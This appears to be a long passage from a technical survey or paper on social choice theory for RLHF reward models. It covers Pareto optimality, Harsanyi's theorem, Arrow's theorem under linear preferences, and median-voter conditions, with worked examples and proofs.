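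The evidence also comes from scores rather than rankings, and someone who rates every response 20 points lower on a bad day still ranks them in the same order. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons reflect stable preferences, especially when one response is clearly better. They propose checking the answers before combining them, for example by asking some questions twice.

A defender of PO can accept all of this. PO governs unanimous preferences, so evidence that an answer is not a preference is a reason to discard the answer rather than the axiom. The problem affects both rankings and uncertain prospects, and it is worse for majority axioms, because an odd number of random answers on a pair always produces a majority but is rarely unanimous.

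### Many voters or a few principles

In a large group, the more common problem is that unanimity rarely occurs. If 95% of a population prefers a to b, ten randomly chosen people all do so about 60% of the time, but a hundred do so only 0.6% of the time. If even one person votes the other way, deliberately or by mistake, Pareto optimality no longer requires the rule to rank a above b. The reversal rates that Nasipuri and colleagues reported for the Habermas Machine data imply that groups of five were unanimous on about a quarter of the pairs.

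The number of features also matters. Suppose the voters' weight vectors point in independent, uniformly random directions. A theorem James Wendel proved in 1962 implies that all n voters favor some common direction with probability one half when n is twice the number of features. With two features and ten voters, the probability is only 2%. With hundreds of features, hundreds of voters will usually share some preference, but few response pairs will show it, because on average all n voters favor only one direction in 2ⁿ.

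Hollender and Kraiczy avoid the problem by treating a few written principles as the voters. If the principles are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, unanimity should be fairly common, and there is a strong case for giving a higher reward to a response that is better on all three. If a single judge applies all three principles using the same forecasts, the duel problem does not arise either.

This version of PO is only as good as its list of principles. If the list omits brevity, a response that is slightly better on all three principles must outrank one a tenth as long, even if every reader would prefer the shorter one. Ghafouri and colleagues also have doubts about the choice of principles and about language models that act as judges.

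### PO for every pair of feature vectors

The stronger version of PO that Hollender and Kraiczy use covers every direction of difference, not just those between ranked candidates. If voter i has the weight vector vᵢ, it requires

⟨θ, x⟩ > 0 whenever ⟨vᵢ, x⟩ > 0 for every voter i.

If no direction x pleases every voter, every θ satisfies this condition. Otherwise, θ satisfies it if and only if

θ = λ₁v₁ + … + λₙvₙ,

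where no λᵢ is negative and at least one is positive.

One half of the proof is immediate. If θ has this form and every voter prefers x, then ⟨θ, x⟩ is positive because it is a weighted sum of the positive numbers ⟨vᵢ, x⟩, with nonnegative weights that are not all zero.

The other half uses Farkas' lemma, a classical result on linear inequalities. The lemma says that if θ is not a nonnegative combination of the vᵢ, then there is an x with

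⟨vᵢ, x⟩ ≥ 0 for every i, and ⟨θ, x⟩ < 0.

Some voters may be indifferent to this x. If so, we can add a small multiple εy to x, where y is a direction to which every voter gives a positive reward. Every voter strictly prefers x + εy, but for small enough ε its reward under θ is still negative, which violates PO. So θ must be a nonnegative combination. The coefficients cannot all be zero, because θ = 0 would give y a reward of zero.

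With two voters and two features, we can draw the result. In the example about detail and humour, the voters' weight vectors are (3, −1) and (−1, 3). Drawn as arrows from the origin, they are about 127° apart. PO allows any θ in the wedge between them, including the edges. The vector (1, 1) is in the wedge because it is the sum of half of each arrow. The vector (−1, 1) is outside, since writing it as a combination of the arrows requires coefficients of −1/4 and 1/4. With θ = (−1, 1), the direction (2, 1) gets a reward of −1, although the voters give it rewards of 5 and 1.

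The directions that both voters prefer form a second wedge, which is 180° − 127° = 53° wide. As the voters disagree more, the wedge of permitted θ widens and the wedge of shared preferences narrows.

A θ that satisfies PO on the observed candidates can still lie outside the permitted wedge. In the six-candidate example where a Bradley–Terry reward reversed a unanimous preference, the voters' weights were (1, 4) and (−1, 0). They agreed on one observed pair, and any θ with θ₂ > 2θ₁ ranks that pair correctly. The vector (1, 3) meets this condition but lies outside the wedge. It gives the direction (−10, 3) a reward of −1, while both voters give it a positive reward.

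With two or more features, no rule that uses only rankings can guarantee PO in every direction. If all voters have the same weight vector v, this guarantee requires θ to point exactly along v, but other vectors produce the same rankings. The vector-sum rule, which uses a preselected vector for each ranking, therefore guarantees PO only for the candidates the voters have ranked.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the choice of weights

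In 1955, Harsanyi proved a closely related theorem about lotteries whose probabilities everyone agrees on. A person's expected utility from a lottery is the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. In the linear model's terms, the probabilities are the lottery's features and the utilities are the person's weights.

In Gilboa and colleagues' summary of the theorem, if each individual and society maximise expected utility, and society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is, then society's utility function is a linear combination of the individuals' utility functions. If society also respects unanimous strict preferences, and at least one exists, the coefficients can be chosen to be nonnegative and not all zero, as in the result for θ.

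In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the assumption that society should maximise expected utility. Suppose two patients need the only dose of a drug, and society gives their utilities equal weight. Harsanyi's sum is the same whether a doctor gives the dose to the first patient, gives it to the second or tosses a coin. Diamond thought the coin toss better because it gives both patients a chance. The linear model makes the same assumption when it requires a linear output, because a response halfway between two others can then never rank above both, even if voters would welcome the compromise.

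Sen and the economist John Weymark raised a different objection. The utilities in the theorem describe how people choose between lotteries and need not measure how well off people are. Their sum therefore need not measure total welfare, so the theorem does not by itself support utilitarianism. Mongin and the economist Marc Fleurbaey defended the theorem's utilitarian significance in 2016, according to the obituary *Philippe Mongin*.

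Peitler and Schlag (2024) point out in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that the theorem also leaves the weights open. In the two-voter picture, every θ in the 127° wedge satisfies PO, and the wedge covers about a third of all directions. Its edges are the voters' own vectors, so PO allows a rule to copy one voter every time and ignore the other. With a thousand voters, a rule that gives one person's vector a coefficient of 1 and everyone else's 0 likewise satisfies PO, and that person is a dictator. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that their restricted condition does not exclude dictatorship either.

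Peitler and Schlag fix the weights by adding axioms, including one that treats all individuals alike. Their rules rescale each person's utilities so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1, and then add them up. In one version, the worst and best options come from those available, so adding an option can change the weights. For example, suppose the two voters in the picture rank candidates at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rescaling gives the voters equal weight, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) tie. Adding a candidate at (3, 0) widens the first voter's range of rewards from 4 to 10 and the second's from 4 to 6. The first voter's vector now counts for less than the second's, and (0, 1) beats (1, 0) by 1.00 to 0.73.

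The other version takes the worst and best from all possible options, so the weights no longer depend on which ones are available. But linear rewards over the whole feature space have no maximum or minimum, so a developer would first have to decide which responses count as possible. Both versions also need each voter's utilities, which rankings do not provide.

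## Arrow's theorem when preferences are linear

A rule that always returns the same voter's ranking satisfies Pareto optimality (PO). Unless the candidates all lie on one line, these are the only rules that satisfy both PO and independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Arrow's theorem therefore holds for linear preferences, even when only a tiny share of all rankings is feasible.

The theorem applies to a finite set of candidates with distinct feature vectors, not all on one line, and at least two voters, who may have any weights that do not tie two candidates. A rule that returns a ranking for every profile of feasible rankings satisfies PO and IIA if and only if it always returns the ranking of one fixed voter.

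Copying voter 1's ranking satisfies IIA as well as PO, because the output's order of a and b depends only on how voter 1 orders them. To prove the converse, we find a dictator for each non-collinear triple of candidates, then show that all these dictators are the same voter.

### A dictator for each triple

Three candidates a, b and c that do not lie on a line form a free triple, so voters can rank them in any of the six orders. If a θ that produces one of these orders ties two other candidates, a small change in θ breaks the tie without changing the order of a, b and c.

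By IIA, the collective order of a, b and c depends only on how the voters order these three. The rule therefore induces a rule on the triple that allows each voter any of the six orders and also satisfies PO and IIA. This is Arrow's original setting in the version used in *Arrow's Theorem Through a Fixpoint Argument* (2019), where both the inputs and the output are strict rankings. The standard proof has two parts.

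A group G is decisive for a over b if the output ranks a above b whenever all members of G do. Suppose we know only that the output ranks a above b when all members of G do and everyone else prefers b to a. Let the members of G submit a ≻ b ≻ c, and let all other voters rank b first, with a and c in either order. The output ranks a above b by assumption, and b above c because everyone agrees. It therefore ranks a above c, however the voters outside G order those two, so IIA makes G decisive for a over c. If G submits c ≻ a ≻ b and the others rank a last, the same reasoning makes G decisive for c over b. Repeating these two steps makes G decisive for every pair in the triple.

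Decisive groups also shrink. PO makes the group of all voters decisive. Split any decisive group with at least two members into two parts, G₁ and G₂, and consider this profile:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| G₁ | a ≻ b ≻ c |
| G₂ | b ≻ c ≻ a |
| Everyone else | c ≻ a ≻ b |

The output ranks b above c, because both parts of the decisive group prefer b. If it also ranks b above a, then G₂ is decisive, because only G₂ prefers b to a. If it ranks a above b, then it also ranks a above c. Only G₁ prefers a to c, so G₁ is decisive. Either way a smaller group is decisive, and repeating the step leaves a single voter, who is the dictator for the triple.

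### One dictator for all the candidates

Two free triples that share a pair have the same dictator. If they had different dictators, those two voters could disagree about the shared pair, and the output would have to match both of their rankings.

It remains to link every pair to every other pair through such triples:

- Each pair belongs to a free triple, because some candidate lies off the line through the two.
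- Two pairs with a common candidate, {a, b} and {a, c}, lie in one free triple if a, b and c are not on a line. If they are, choose a candidate p off that line. The free triples {a, b, p} and {a, c, p} share the pair {a, p}.
- Two pairs with no common candidate, {a, b} and {c, e}, are both linked to {b, c}.

One voter therefore dictates the order of every pair, which completes the proof.

When three candidates lie on a line, adding a fourth off the line leaves dictatorships as the only rules that satisfy PO and IIA. If a, b and c are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), only two rankings of them are feasible, and majority voting between the two satisfies PO and IIA. Once p is added at (0, 1), voters can submit rankings that order a, b and p as a ≻ b ≻ p, b ≻ p ≻ a and p ≻ a ≻ b, which form a majority cycle. Any rule that satisfies PO and IIA must then always copy the same voter's ranking, including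 the order of a, b and c.

The share of feasible rankings does not matter as long as the free triples remain. With two features and ten candidates in general position, only one ranking in 40,320 is feasible, but all 120 triples are free.

The proof never uses the requirement that the output be feasible, so the theorem holds with or without it. When voters' preferences are linear, only dictatorships satisfy PO and IIA, even if we add slack to each reward or replace the linear reward with a polynomial or a neural network.

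Adding voters does not help either. *Characterization of Domains Admitting Nondictatorial Social Welfare Functions and Nonmanipulable Voting Procedures* (Kalai and Muller, 1977) proved that for any set of permitted strict rankings, a non-dictatorial rule with unanimity and IIA exists for n voters exactly when one exists for two.

### All candidates on one line

When the candidates all lie on one line, the two feasible rankings are opposites, and a voter's order of any one pair determines the whole ranking. Every rule therefore satisfies IIA. PO determines the output only when the voters are unanimous. With three voters, six of the eight profiles are not unanimous, and a rule can return either ranking for each. That gives 2⁶ = 64 rules with feasible outputs that satisfy PO and IIA, and only three of them always return the same voter's ranking. Majority voting is among the other 61. May's theorem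 supports it here without further assumptions, because the voters are in effect choosing between two options.

Real responses rarely lie exactly on a line unless the developer describes them by a single number, such as length. Candidates that are nearly on a line still satisfy the theorem's condition, but the result then depends heavily on allowing any weights. For example, a = (0, 0), b = (1, 0.01) and c = (2, 0) form a free triple, but a voter puts b first or last only if the second feature has more than 100 times the weight of the first, which is true of about 0.6% of all directions of θ. The theorem shows only that majority voting fails on some profile, and here a majority cycle would be very unusual because it needs at least one voter who puts b first and another who puts b last.

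### The majority axioms against IIA

One free triple and three voters are enough to prove, without Arrow's theorem, that PMC conflicts with IIA. Suppose the voters submit a ≻ b ≻ c, b ≻ c ≻ a and c ≻ a ≻ b. To find the collective order of two candidates, we move the third to last place in every ranking. This doesn't change any voter's order of the two, so under IIA their collective order cannot change either.

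| Moved to last place | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Majority ranking | Order required in the original profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | a ≻ b ≻ c | b ≻ a ≻ c | a ≻ b ≻ c | a ≻ b ≻ c | a above b |
| a | b ≻ c ≻ a | b ≻ c ≻ a | c ≻ b ≻ a | b ≻ c ≻ a | b above c |
| b | a ≻ c ≻ b | c ≻ a ≻ b | c ≻ a ≻ b | c ≻ a ≻ b | c above a |

PMC requires the rule to return the majority ranking in each row. The orders in the last column form a cycle, so no ranking for the original profile meets all three requirements.

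Majority consistency conflicts with IIA in the same way. In each row, two of the three voters put the same candidate first, so majority consistency requires the rule to put that candidate first too, and the same cycle follows.

Adding candidates does not remove the conflict with PMC. Suppose a majority prefers a to b in some profile. Let everyone in that majority switch to the same feasible ranking with a above b. PMC requires the rule to return this ranking, so by IIA the original output must also have a above b. Under PMC and IIA, the rule must therefore follow the majority on every pair, which is impossible when majority preferences form a cycle. A similar argument works for majority consistency if a, b and c are three corners of the convex hull of the candidates. Each corner comes first under some weights, so the voters in the majority can all switch to rankings with their preferred corner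 first.

With two voters, the three axioms are compatible, because copying one voter satisfies them all. With three or more, PMC and IIA imply PO, so the rule must copy a dictator. But if all the other voters submit the same ranking and it differs from the dictator's, PMC requires the rule to return theirs.

PO and IIA are compatible only under dictatorship, and PMC and IIA are incompatible. IIA also conflicts with majority consistency, which applies only when more than half of the voters have the same favourite, so the conflict with PMC does not show that PMC is too strong a requirement. An example with five voters shows that PMC also conflicts with Maskin's weaker version of IIA.

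### Saturating domains

The method of finding local dictators and linking them comes from economics. Economists had long known that Arrow's assumption of unrestricted preferences does not suit their models, in which people normally prefer more of a good to less. *Social welfare functions when preferences are convex, strictly monotonic, and continuous* (Kalai, Muller and Satterthwaite, 1979) showed that the theorem still holds under such restrictions. Its alternatives are bundles of at least three public goods, in any nonnegative amounts.

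Le Breton and Weymark (2002), in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, survey the results that followed and set out the key definitions:

- A pair of alternatives is trivial if some voter has only one possible preference over it.
- Two pairs are strongly connected if together they form a free triple.
- Two pairs are connected if a finite chain of pairs joins them, with each pair strongly connected to the next.
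- A domain, meaning a set of permitted profiles, is saturating if it has at least two nontrivial pairs and every two nontrivial pairs are connected.

If all voters have the same saturating set of permitted preferences, every rule that satisfies IIA and PO is dictatorial. The survey's definition of a free triple allows ties, so voters must be able to rank the triple in all thirteen ways, but the argument is the same for strict rankings. The result requires the free triples to be connected, because if two are not, one voter may dictate one of them while a second voter dictates the other.

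Le Breton and Weymark treat linear preferences explicitly in two examples. In the first, the alternatives are bundles of goods and every weight is positive. Kalai and colleagues proved that this domain is saturating with three or more goods, whereas with two goods a rule that follows the voter with the median trade-off satisfies Arrow's conditions. In the second, as in Harsanyi's theorem, the alternatives are lotteries over a fixed list of prizes, and voters rank them by expected utility. Le Breton proved in 1986 that this domain is saturating when there are at least three prizes. Le Breton and Weymark note that three lotteries form a free triple exactly when they do not lie on a line.

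Both examples have infinitely many alternatives, so the proofs can use any intermediate alternatives needed to link two pairs. A developer has a finite set of responses, and the links must use only those. The argument with the candidate p provides such links. A literature search in October 2026 found no paper that states the theorem for linear social choice, but the proof is a straightforward application of the method of Kalai and colleagues.

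Political scientists have studied the same question for Euclidean preferences, in which each voter has an ideal point and ranks alternatives by distance from it. Kim Border proved Arrow's theorem for these preferences in 1984, for alternatives that fill a space of two or more dimensions. Border's proof and the later ones relied on the space being unbounded, according to *Arrow's Theorem in Spatial Environments* (Ehlers and Storcken, 2002). This is a limitation if the alternatives are government policies subject to a budget. Ehlers and Storcken extended the theorem to bounded, closed, convex sets of alternatives with a non-empty interior.

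Euclidean preferences are closely related to linear ones. For a voter with ideal point β,

−‖x − β‖² = 2⟨β, x⟩ − ‖x‖² − ‖β‖².

The last term is the same for every candidate, so the voter ranks candidates by a linear reward with one extra feature, ‖x‖², whose weight is always −1. If all feature vectors have length 1, the extra feature is the same for every candidate and the two models produce the same rankings.

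On a line, a Euclidean voter whose ideal point is near the middle one of three candidates ranks that candidate first, which no linear voter can do. But no Euclidean voter ranks the middle candidate last, so there are still no free triples, and majority voting with an odd number of voters satisfies all of Arrow's conditions.

Le Breton and Weymark conclude that some version of Arrow's theorem typically holds for the economic domains of interest, except when the alternatives are one-dimensional and preferences have a single peak. Linear preferences with unrestricted weights fit this pattern.

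### Which condition to give up

All the linear rules considered so far violate IIA. LCPO and the vector sum satisfy PO and treat all voters alike, so by the theorem they violate IIA. Linear Kemeny does not satisfy PO, but it satisfies PMC, which conflicts with IIA. Leximax plurality satisfies majority consistency, which also conflicts with IIA. Bradley–Terry fitting satisfies neither PO nor PMC in general, but it returns the Borda ranking on a free triple, where the Borda count violates IIA.

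The cyclic profile above shows how LCPO does so. Each candidate has one majority win, so with alphabetical tie-breaking LCPO returns a ≻ b ≻ c. If all three voters move b to last place, c has two wins and LCPO returns c ≻ a ≻ b. The order of a and c has reversed, although no voter has changed how they rank those two.

Giving up PO instead of IIA gains almost nothing. *Social Welfare Functionals on Restricted Domains and in Economic Environments* (Bordes, Hammond and Le Breton, 2004) extends a 1972 theorem by the economist Robert Wilson to saturating domains. Wilson's theorem replaces PO with a much weaker condition, which only prevents the rule from fixing the order of two candidates in advance. The remaining rules are a dictatorship, an inverse dictatorship that always reverses one voter's preferences, and a rule that ties all the candidates. A usable rule without a dictator therefore requires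 dropping IIA or restricting the voters' preferences.

How much this matters depends on how strong the case for IIA is. Its main attraction is stability. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, give an example from language model benchmarks. They treat accuracy, running time and output length as three voters and rank models by their average place, which is equivalent to the Borda count. Among 15 models compared on a set of history questions, Claude-3-Opus ranks third and GPT-3.5 fifth. Adding Llama-2, which is less accurate than all 15, moves GPT-3.5 up to fourth and Claude-3-Opus down to fifth. Llama-2 is faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so of the two, only Claude-3-Opus drops a place on running time.

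Gordienko and colleagues found such reversals in 44 of 57 subjects. Majority voting on each pair avoids them, but it produced cycles in 51 of the 57.

However, IIA compares profiles on a fixed set of candidates, so guaranteeing this kind of stability when candidates are added requires a separate condition. For example, a rule could copy voter 1's ranking when the number of candidates is even and voter 2's when it is odd. It would satisfy IIA on every set, but adding one candidate could reverse the whole ranking.

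The linear model also gives an argument against IIA that does not need Maskin's assumption that all candidates look alike. Suppose a is at (1, 0), b is at (0, 1) and c is at (0, 3), and consider voters whose weights are both positive. If a voter submits a ≻ c ≻ b, then θ₁ > 3θ₂, so the reward gap between a and b is more than two thirds of the reward of a. If a voter submits c ≻ a ≻ b, then θ₁ < 3θ₂, and the gap is less than two thirds of the reward of a. The position of c therefore gives information about how much a voter prefers a to b, relative to that voter's reward for a. This information follows from the known features of c, not from a guess based on the number of candidates ranked between a and b.

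More fundamentally, IIA conflicts with the purpose of a reward model. Developers fit a single θ to all the comparisons so that people's judgements about some responses inform the ranking of others. Under IIA, only direct comparisons of a and b may affect their order. Other evidence is arguably unnecessary when every voter has compared a and b directly, but annotators compare few pairs and sometimes make mistakes, so developers have good reason to use it.

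These arguments make IIA the natural condition to drop when the voters are people. The choice is less clear when the voters are written principles, as in the work of Hollender and Kraiczy. A dictatorship then follows one principle, such as harmlessness, regardless of the others. Some developers might accept that for dangerous requests. The theorem also has less force here because it assumes that each voter could have any weights. If the meaning of each principle is fixed, the rule may have to handle only one profile, and IIA places no constraint on a single profile.

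### Whether Arrow's theorem limits training on human feedback

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, used Arrow's theorem to argue that no unique voting rule can train a language model on human feedback while treating every annotator equally. Mishra states the theorem for all possible rankings, with ties, of sequences of prompts and responses, and does not consider features or restrictions on preferences. The argument could therefore fail if real preferences have more structure than Arrow assumed. Arrow's impossibility still holds for linear preferences, one widely used kind of structure, provided that the weights are unrestricted.

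Arrow's theorem does not, however, rule out equal treatment of annotators, which is anonymity. LCPO, linear Kemeny and Bradley–Terry fitting all satisfy it. The theorem excludes only rules that satisfy PO and IIA and have no dictator. Mishra notes that having no dictator is a weak condition, since a process in which two annotators held all the power would also be undemocratic. This weakness makes the impossibility more striking.

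Arrow's theorem shows that no rule meets all its conditions, so it is not a result about uniqueness. Without IIA, many rules meet the remaining conditions. In ordinary voting, other axioms can single one out, as Young and Levenglick showed for Kemeny's rule and Maskin for the Borda count. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), which mentions Mishra's application of the theorem, points to the large literature on weakening Arrow's conditions.

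Mishra's numerical example illustrates a different problem, which is that reasonable rules disagree:

| Share of annotators | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3 |
| 45% | 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 1 |
| 25% | 3 ≻ 1 ≻ 2 |

Mishra writes that plurality voting selects option 1 and majority rule selects option 2, but the labels appear to be swapped. Option 2 has the most first places, with 45%. If voters eliminate option 3 and then choose between the other two, option 1 wins by 55% to 45%. Pairwise majority voting selects no option, because 55% prefer 1 to 2, 75% prefer 2 to 3 and 70% prefer 3 to 1.

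Mishra recommends that developers disclose their voting rule. The example supports this advice without relying on Arrow's theorem, since two companies could collect identical votes and train their models toward different answers.

Mishra also applies Sen's theorem about individual rights, to argue that no democratically trained model can respect every user's private preferences. The example has three outputs about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it is not (2), and that the matter is complicated (3). Annotator A ranks them 3 ≻ 1 ≻ 2 and annotator B ranks them 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 1. Mishra argues that individual rights require 3 above 1 and 2 above 3, and that this conflicts with PO. But the only preference the annotators share is for 3 over 1, so the ranking 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 1 satisfies every requirement. The conflict would appear if B's ranking were 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3, like Lewd's in Sen's story. Both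 annotators would then prefer 1 to 2, so PO would require 1 above 2, which forms a cycle with the two rights requirements.

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares elections with the training of language models and discusses how their differences affect the interpretation of well-known results. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) emphasises an important difference in the output. Arrow's theorem applies to deterministic rules, whereas a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Random dictatorship, which adopts the whole ranking of an annotator chosen uniformly at random, respects unanimous preferences. It also satisfies a probabilistic version of IIA, because the probability that a ranks above b depends only on how many annotators prefer a to b. A developer who fits one linear reward and always uses the ranking it produces cannot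 avoid Arrow's theorem by randomising in this way.

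## Conditions under which majority rule works for linear preferences

Arrow's theorem holds for linear preferences when voters may have any weights. Majority voting can work without a dictator if the weights vary less or follow a regular pattern across a population. Hollender and Kraiczy say the closest analogue to linear preferences over fixed features is restricted preference domains, the branch of social choice theory that studies such limits.

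### Two features that everyone values

Suppose each candidate has two features, such as scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, and every voter gives both a positive weight. Dividing a weight vector by the sum of its entries leaves its ranking unchanged, so we can write each voter's weights as (w, 1 − w), with w between 0 and 1. The reward gap between a and b is then

w(a₁ − b₁) + (1 − w)(a₂ − b₂).

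The difference between two candidates' scores is a straight line in w, so it crosses zero at most once, and each pair of candidates changes order at most once as w rises from 0 to 1. Such preferences are called single-crossing, which means the voters can be ordered so that, for every pair of candidates a and b, all who prefer a to b are on one side and all who prefer b to a are on the other.

With an odd number of voters, the median voter then agrees with the majority on every pair, as in the argument about linear Kemeny with two features. The median voter's ranking is therefore the majority ranking.

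Take the candidates a = (9, 2), b = (6, 6) and c = (1, 9), and five voters:

| Weight on the first feature | Reward of a | Reward of b | Reward of c | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.4 | 6 | 7.4 | c ≻ b ≻ a |
| 0.4 | 4.8 | 6 | 5.8 | b ≻ c ≻ a |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.0 | b ≻ a ≻ c |
| 0.6 | 6.2 | 6 | 4.2 | a ≻ b ≻ c |
| 0.9 | 8.3 | 6 | 1.8 | a ≻ b ≻ c |

The median voter, with weight 0.5, submits b ≻ a ≻ c. A majority agrees with this ranking on every pair: b beats a by 3–2, b beats c by 4–1 and a beats c by 3–2.

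The rule that returns this ranking has all the properties that Arrow's theorem rules out in general:

- Feasibility: the median voter submitted the output, so some weights produce it.
- PO: a preference that every voter shares is also the median voter's.
- PMC: the output is the majority ranking.
- IIA: the order of a and b depends only on how many voters prefer a to b. A change in people's views of c may make someone else the median voter, but it cannot change that count.
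- Anonymity: only the number of votes matters.

The rule also satisfies Condorcet consistency, majority consistency and winner monotonicity. It is separable because merging two groups adds their majorities.

The Borda count still conflicts with PMC, because three voters with weight 0.6 and two with weight 0.4 submit the same rankings as in the earlier example, a ≻ b ≻ c and b ≻ c ≻ a. But PMC is now compatible with IIA, which Borda still violates.

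Majority rule works even if the two weights are not both positive, as long as one difference between candidates has a positive score under every permitted weight vector, because we can then order the vectors by angle. For example, everyone might value harmlessness while some like humour and others dislike it.

Single-crossing preferences need not be single-peaked, the older condition for which Duncan Black proved a median voter theorem in 1948. For example, if we replace b = (6, 6) with (4, 4), each of the three candidates comes last for some positive weights, so the preferences are not single-peaked. They are still single-crossing, and the median rule still works.

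### Other rules on the same preferences

Rules other than majority rule can also satisfy PO, IIA and anonymity. *Anonymous monotonic social welfare functions* (Sethuraman, Teo and Vohra, 2005) studies rules that add n − 1 dummy voters with fixed rankings to the n real ones and then decide each pair of candidates by majority. These rules satisfy PO because the real voters outnumber the dummies. They also satisfy IIA and anonymity whenever the permitted rankings cannot form a majority cycle on three candidates.

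In the example, four dummy voters who all submit a ≻ b ≻ c would put a above b unless all five real voters preferred b. The output would be a ≻ b ≻ c, which violates PMC. A developer might want this bias if the first feature measured safety.

Sethuraman and colleagues prove that these are the only rules with PO, IIA, anonymity and monotonicity if the permitted rankings exclude such cycles and include some ranking and its exact reverse. Monotonicity here means that extra support for a over b never moves b above a. The example meets both conditions, with a ≻ b ≻ c and c ≻ b ≻ a as the reversed pair. With an even number of voters, one dummy is enough to break ties.

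PMC therefore needs a further argument, and one can be based on neutrality, which rules out a built-in bias toward some candidates. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that, on any set of preferences where some voting rule satisfies PO, anonymity, neutrality, IIA, decisiveness and resistance to misreporting, majority rule is the only one that does. This result defends PMC better than May's theorem because it covers more than two candidates, but it applies only where cycles cannot occur.

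The two-feature condition is realistic when a developer scores responses on two named qualities and annotators disagree only about the trade-off between them. It does not suit a reward model that uses hundreds of features from a neural network, because there is no agreement on whether a higher or lower value of each feature is better.

### How a third feature brings cycles back

With three positively valued features, place candidates 1, 2 and 3 at the unit vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each candidate's reward is then the voter's weight on one feature:

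- Weights (3, 2, 1) produce 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3.
- Weights (1, 3, 2) produce 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 1.
- Weights (2, 1, 3) produce 3 ≻ 1 ≻ 2.

Two of the three voters prefer 1 to 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1.

A simple test shows whether such a cycle can occur. Three candidates that do not lie on a line form a free triple under positive weights if and only if some positive weight vector gives all three the same reward. Small changes to such a vector produce all six orders.

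For the converse, suppose positive weights produce all six orders. Then three voters can have the preferences a ≻ b ≻ c, b ≻ c ≻ a and c ≻ a ≻ b.

1. Moving from the second voter's weights to the first's, we pass a point where a and b tie. Both voters prefer b to c, so c is below the tied pair there.
2. Moving from the second voter's weights to the third's, we also pass a point where a and b tie. Both voters prefer c to a, so c is above the tied pair.
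3. Between these two points, a and b stay tied while c moves from below them to above them, so somewhere all three tie.

Every vector on these paths is positive because it is an average of positive vectors. The argument uses only the three rankings in the cycle, so a triple that is not free cannot produce a majority cycle.

With two features, only the zero weight vector ties three candidates that do not lie on a line, so there are no free triples. With three features, the weight vector (1, 1, 1) ties the unit vectors, which form a free triple. But the candidates (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (2, 2, 1) do not, because the third always scores more than the average of the other two and so can never come last. Narrower limits on the weights remove more free triples. For instance, if every voter gives the first feature more weight than the second, the unit vectors cannot tie and are no longer a free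 triple.

Excluding free triples guarantees that an odd number of voters has a majority ranking, but with three or more features this ranking may be infeasible. Consider three pairs of candidates:

- a = (22, 19, 19) and a′ = (20, 20, 20)
- b = (9, 12, 9) and b′ = (10, 10, 10)
- c = (−1, −1, 2) and c′ = (0, 0, 0)

Six candidates form three pairs, (a, a′), (b, b′) and (c, c′). Every voter with positive weights ranks the first pair above the second and the second above the third, so no triple is free. Three voters have weights (3, 3, 1), (3, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 3). Two of them prefer a to a′, two prefer b to b′ and two prefer c to c′, so the majority ranking is a ≻ a′ ≻ b ≻ b′ ≻ c ≻ c′. Weights that produce this ranking would have to give a − a′, b − b′ and c − c′ positive scores. But these differences are (2, −1, −1), (−1, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2), which add up to zero, so no such weights exist.

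### A common median in every direction

A median can also exist when there are many features. *Intermediate Preferences and the Majority Rule* (Grandmont, 1978) gives a condition for this, and *Majority relation and median representative ordering* (Demange, 2011) summarises it. The condition applies to intermediate preferences, meaning that if two voters agree on a pair of candidates, any voter whose parameters lie between theirs agrees too. Linear preferences have this property because averaging two weight vectors also averages the reward gaps they produce.

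A vector θ* is a common median if, for every direction x, the number ⟨θ*, x⟩ is a median of the voters' numbers ⟨θᵢ, x⟩. Geometrically, no hyperplane through θ* has more than half of the voters strictly on one side. The majority then agrees with θ* on every pair that θ* does not tie. If θ* ranks a above b, then ⟨θ*, x_a − x_b⟩ is positive, and ⟨θᵢ, x_a − x_b⟩ is at least as large for at least half of the voters, so they also rank a above b. These voters are a strict majority when the number of voters is odd.

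The median voter in the two-feature case is an example. Here is one with three features, again with the candidates at the unit vectors:

| Voter | Weights | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (11, 10, 9) | 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3 |
| 2 | (8, 12, 10) | 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 1 |
| 3 | (17, 6, 7) | 1 ≻ 3 ≻ 2 |
| 4 | (10, 8, 12) | 3 ≻ 1 ≻ 2 |
| 5 | (13, 14, 3) | 2 ≻ 1 ≻ 3 |

Voters 2 and 3 lie in opposite directions from voter 1, and so do voters 4 and 5. In any direction, each of these pairs has one voter on either side of voter 1, or both level with voter 1, so voter 1 is the median in every direction. The majority ranking is 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3, by three votes to two on each pair of candidates, although only voter 1 submitted it. Voter 1's weights would also give the majority ranking of any other candidates, so the majority ranking is always feasible here.

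If voter 3 changes to weights of (11, 6, 13) and submits 3 ≻ 1 ≻ 2, this balance is lost and the majorities form a cycle. Demange considers conditions of this kind so strong that they are likely to fail, and notes that changing one person's preferences typically leads to cycles.

The condition is more plausible in a very large population, where it holds exactly if the weights are distributed symmetrically around a centre, as in a normal distribution. In a finite sample from such a population, the majority will usually agree with the centre on pairs where opinion is lopsided, but may disagree where opinion is nearly even. The condition depends on the electorate as a whole, so a developer cannot guarantee it by limiting which weights each person may have.

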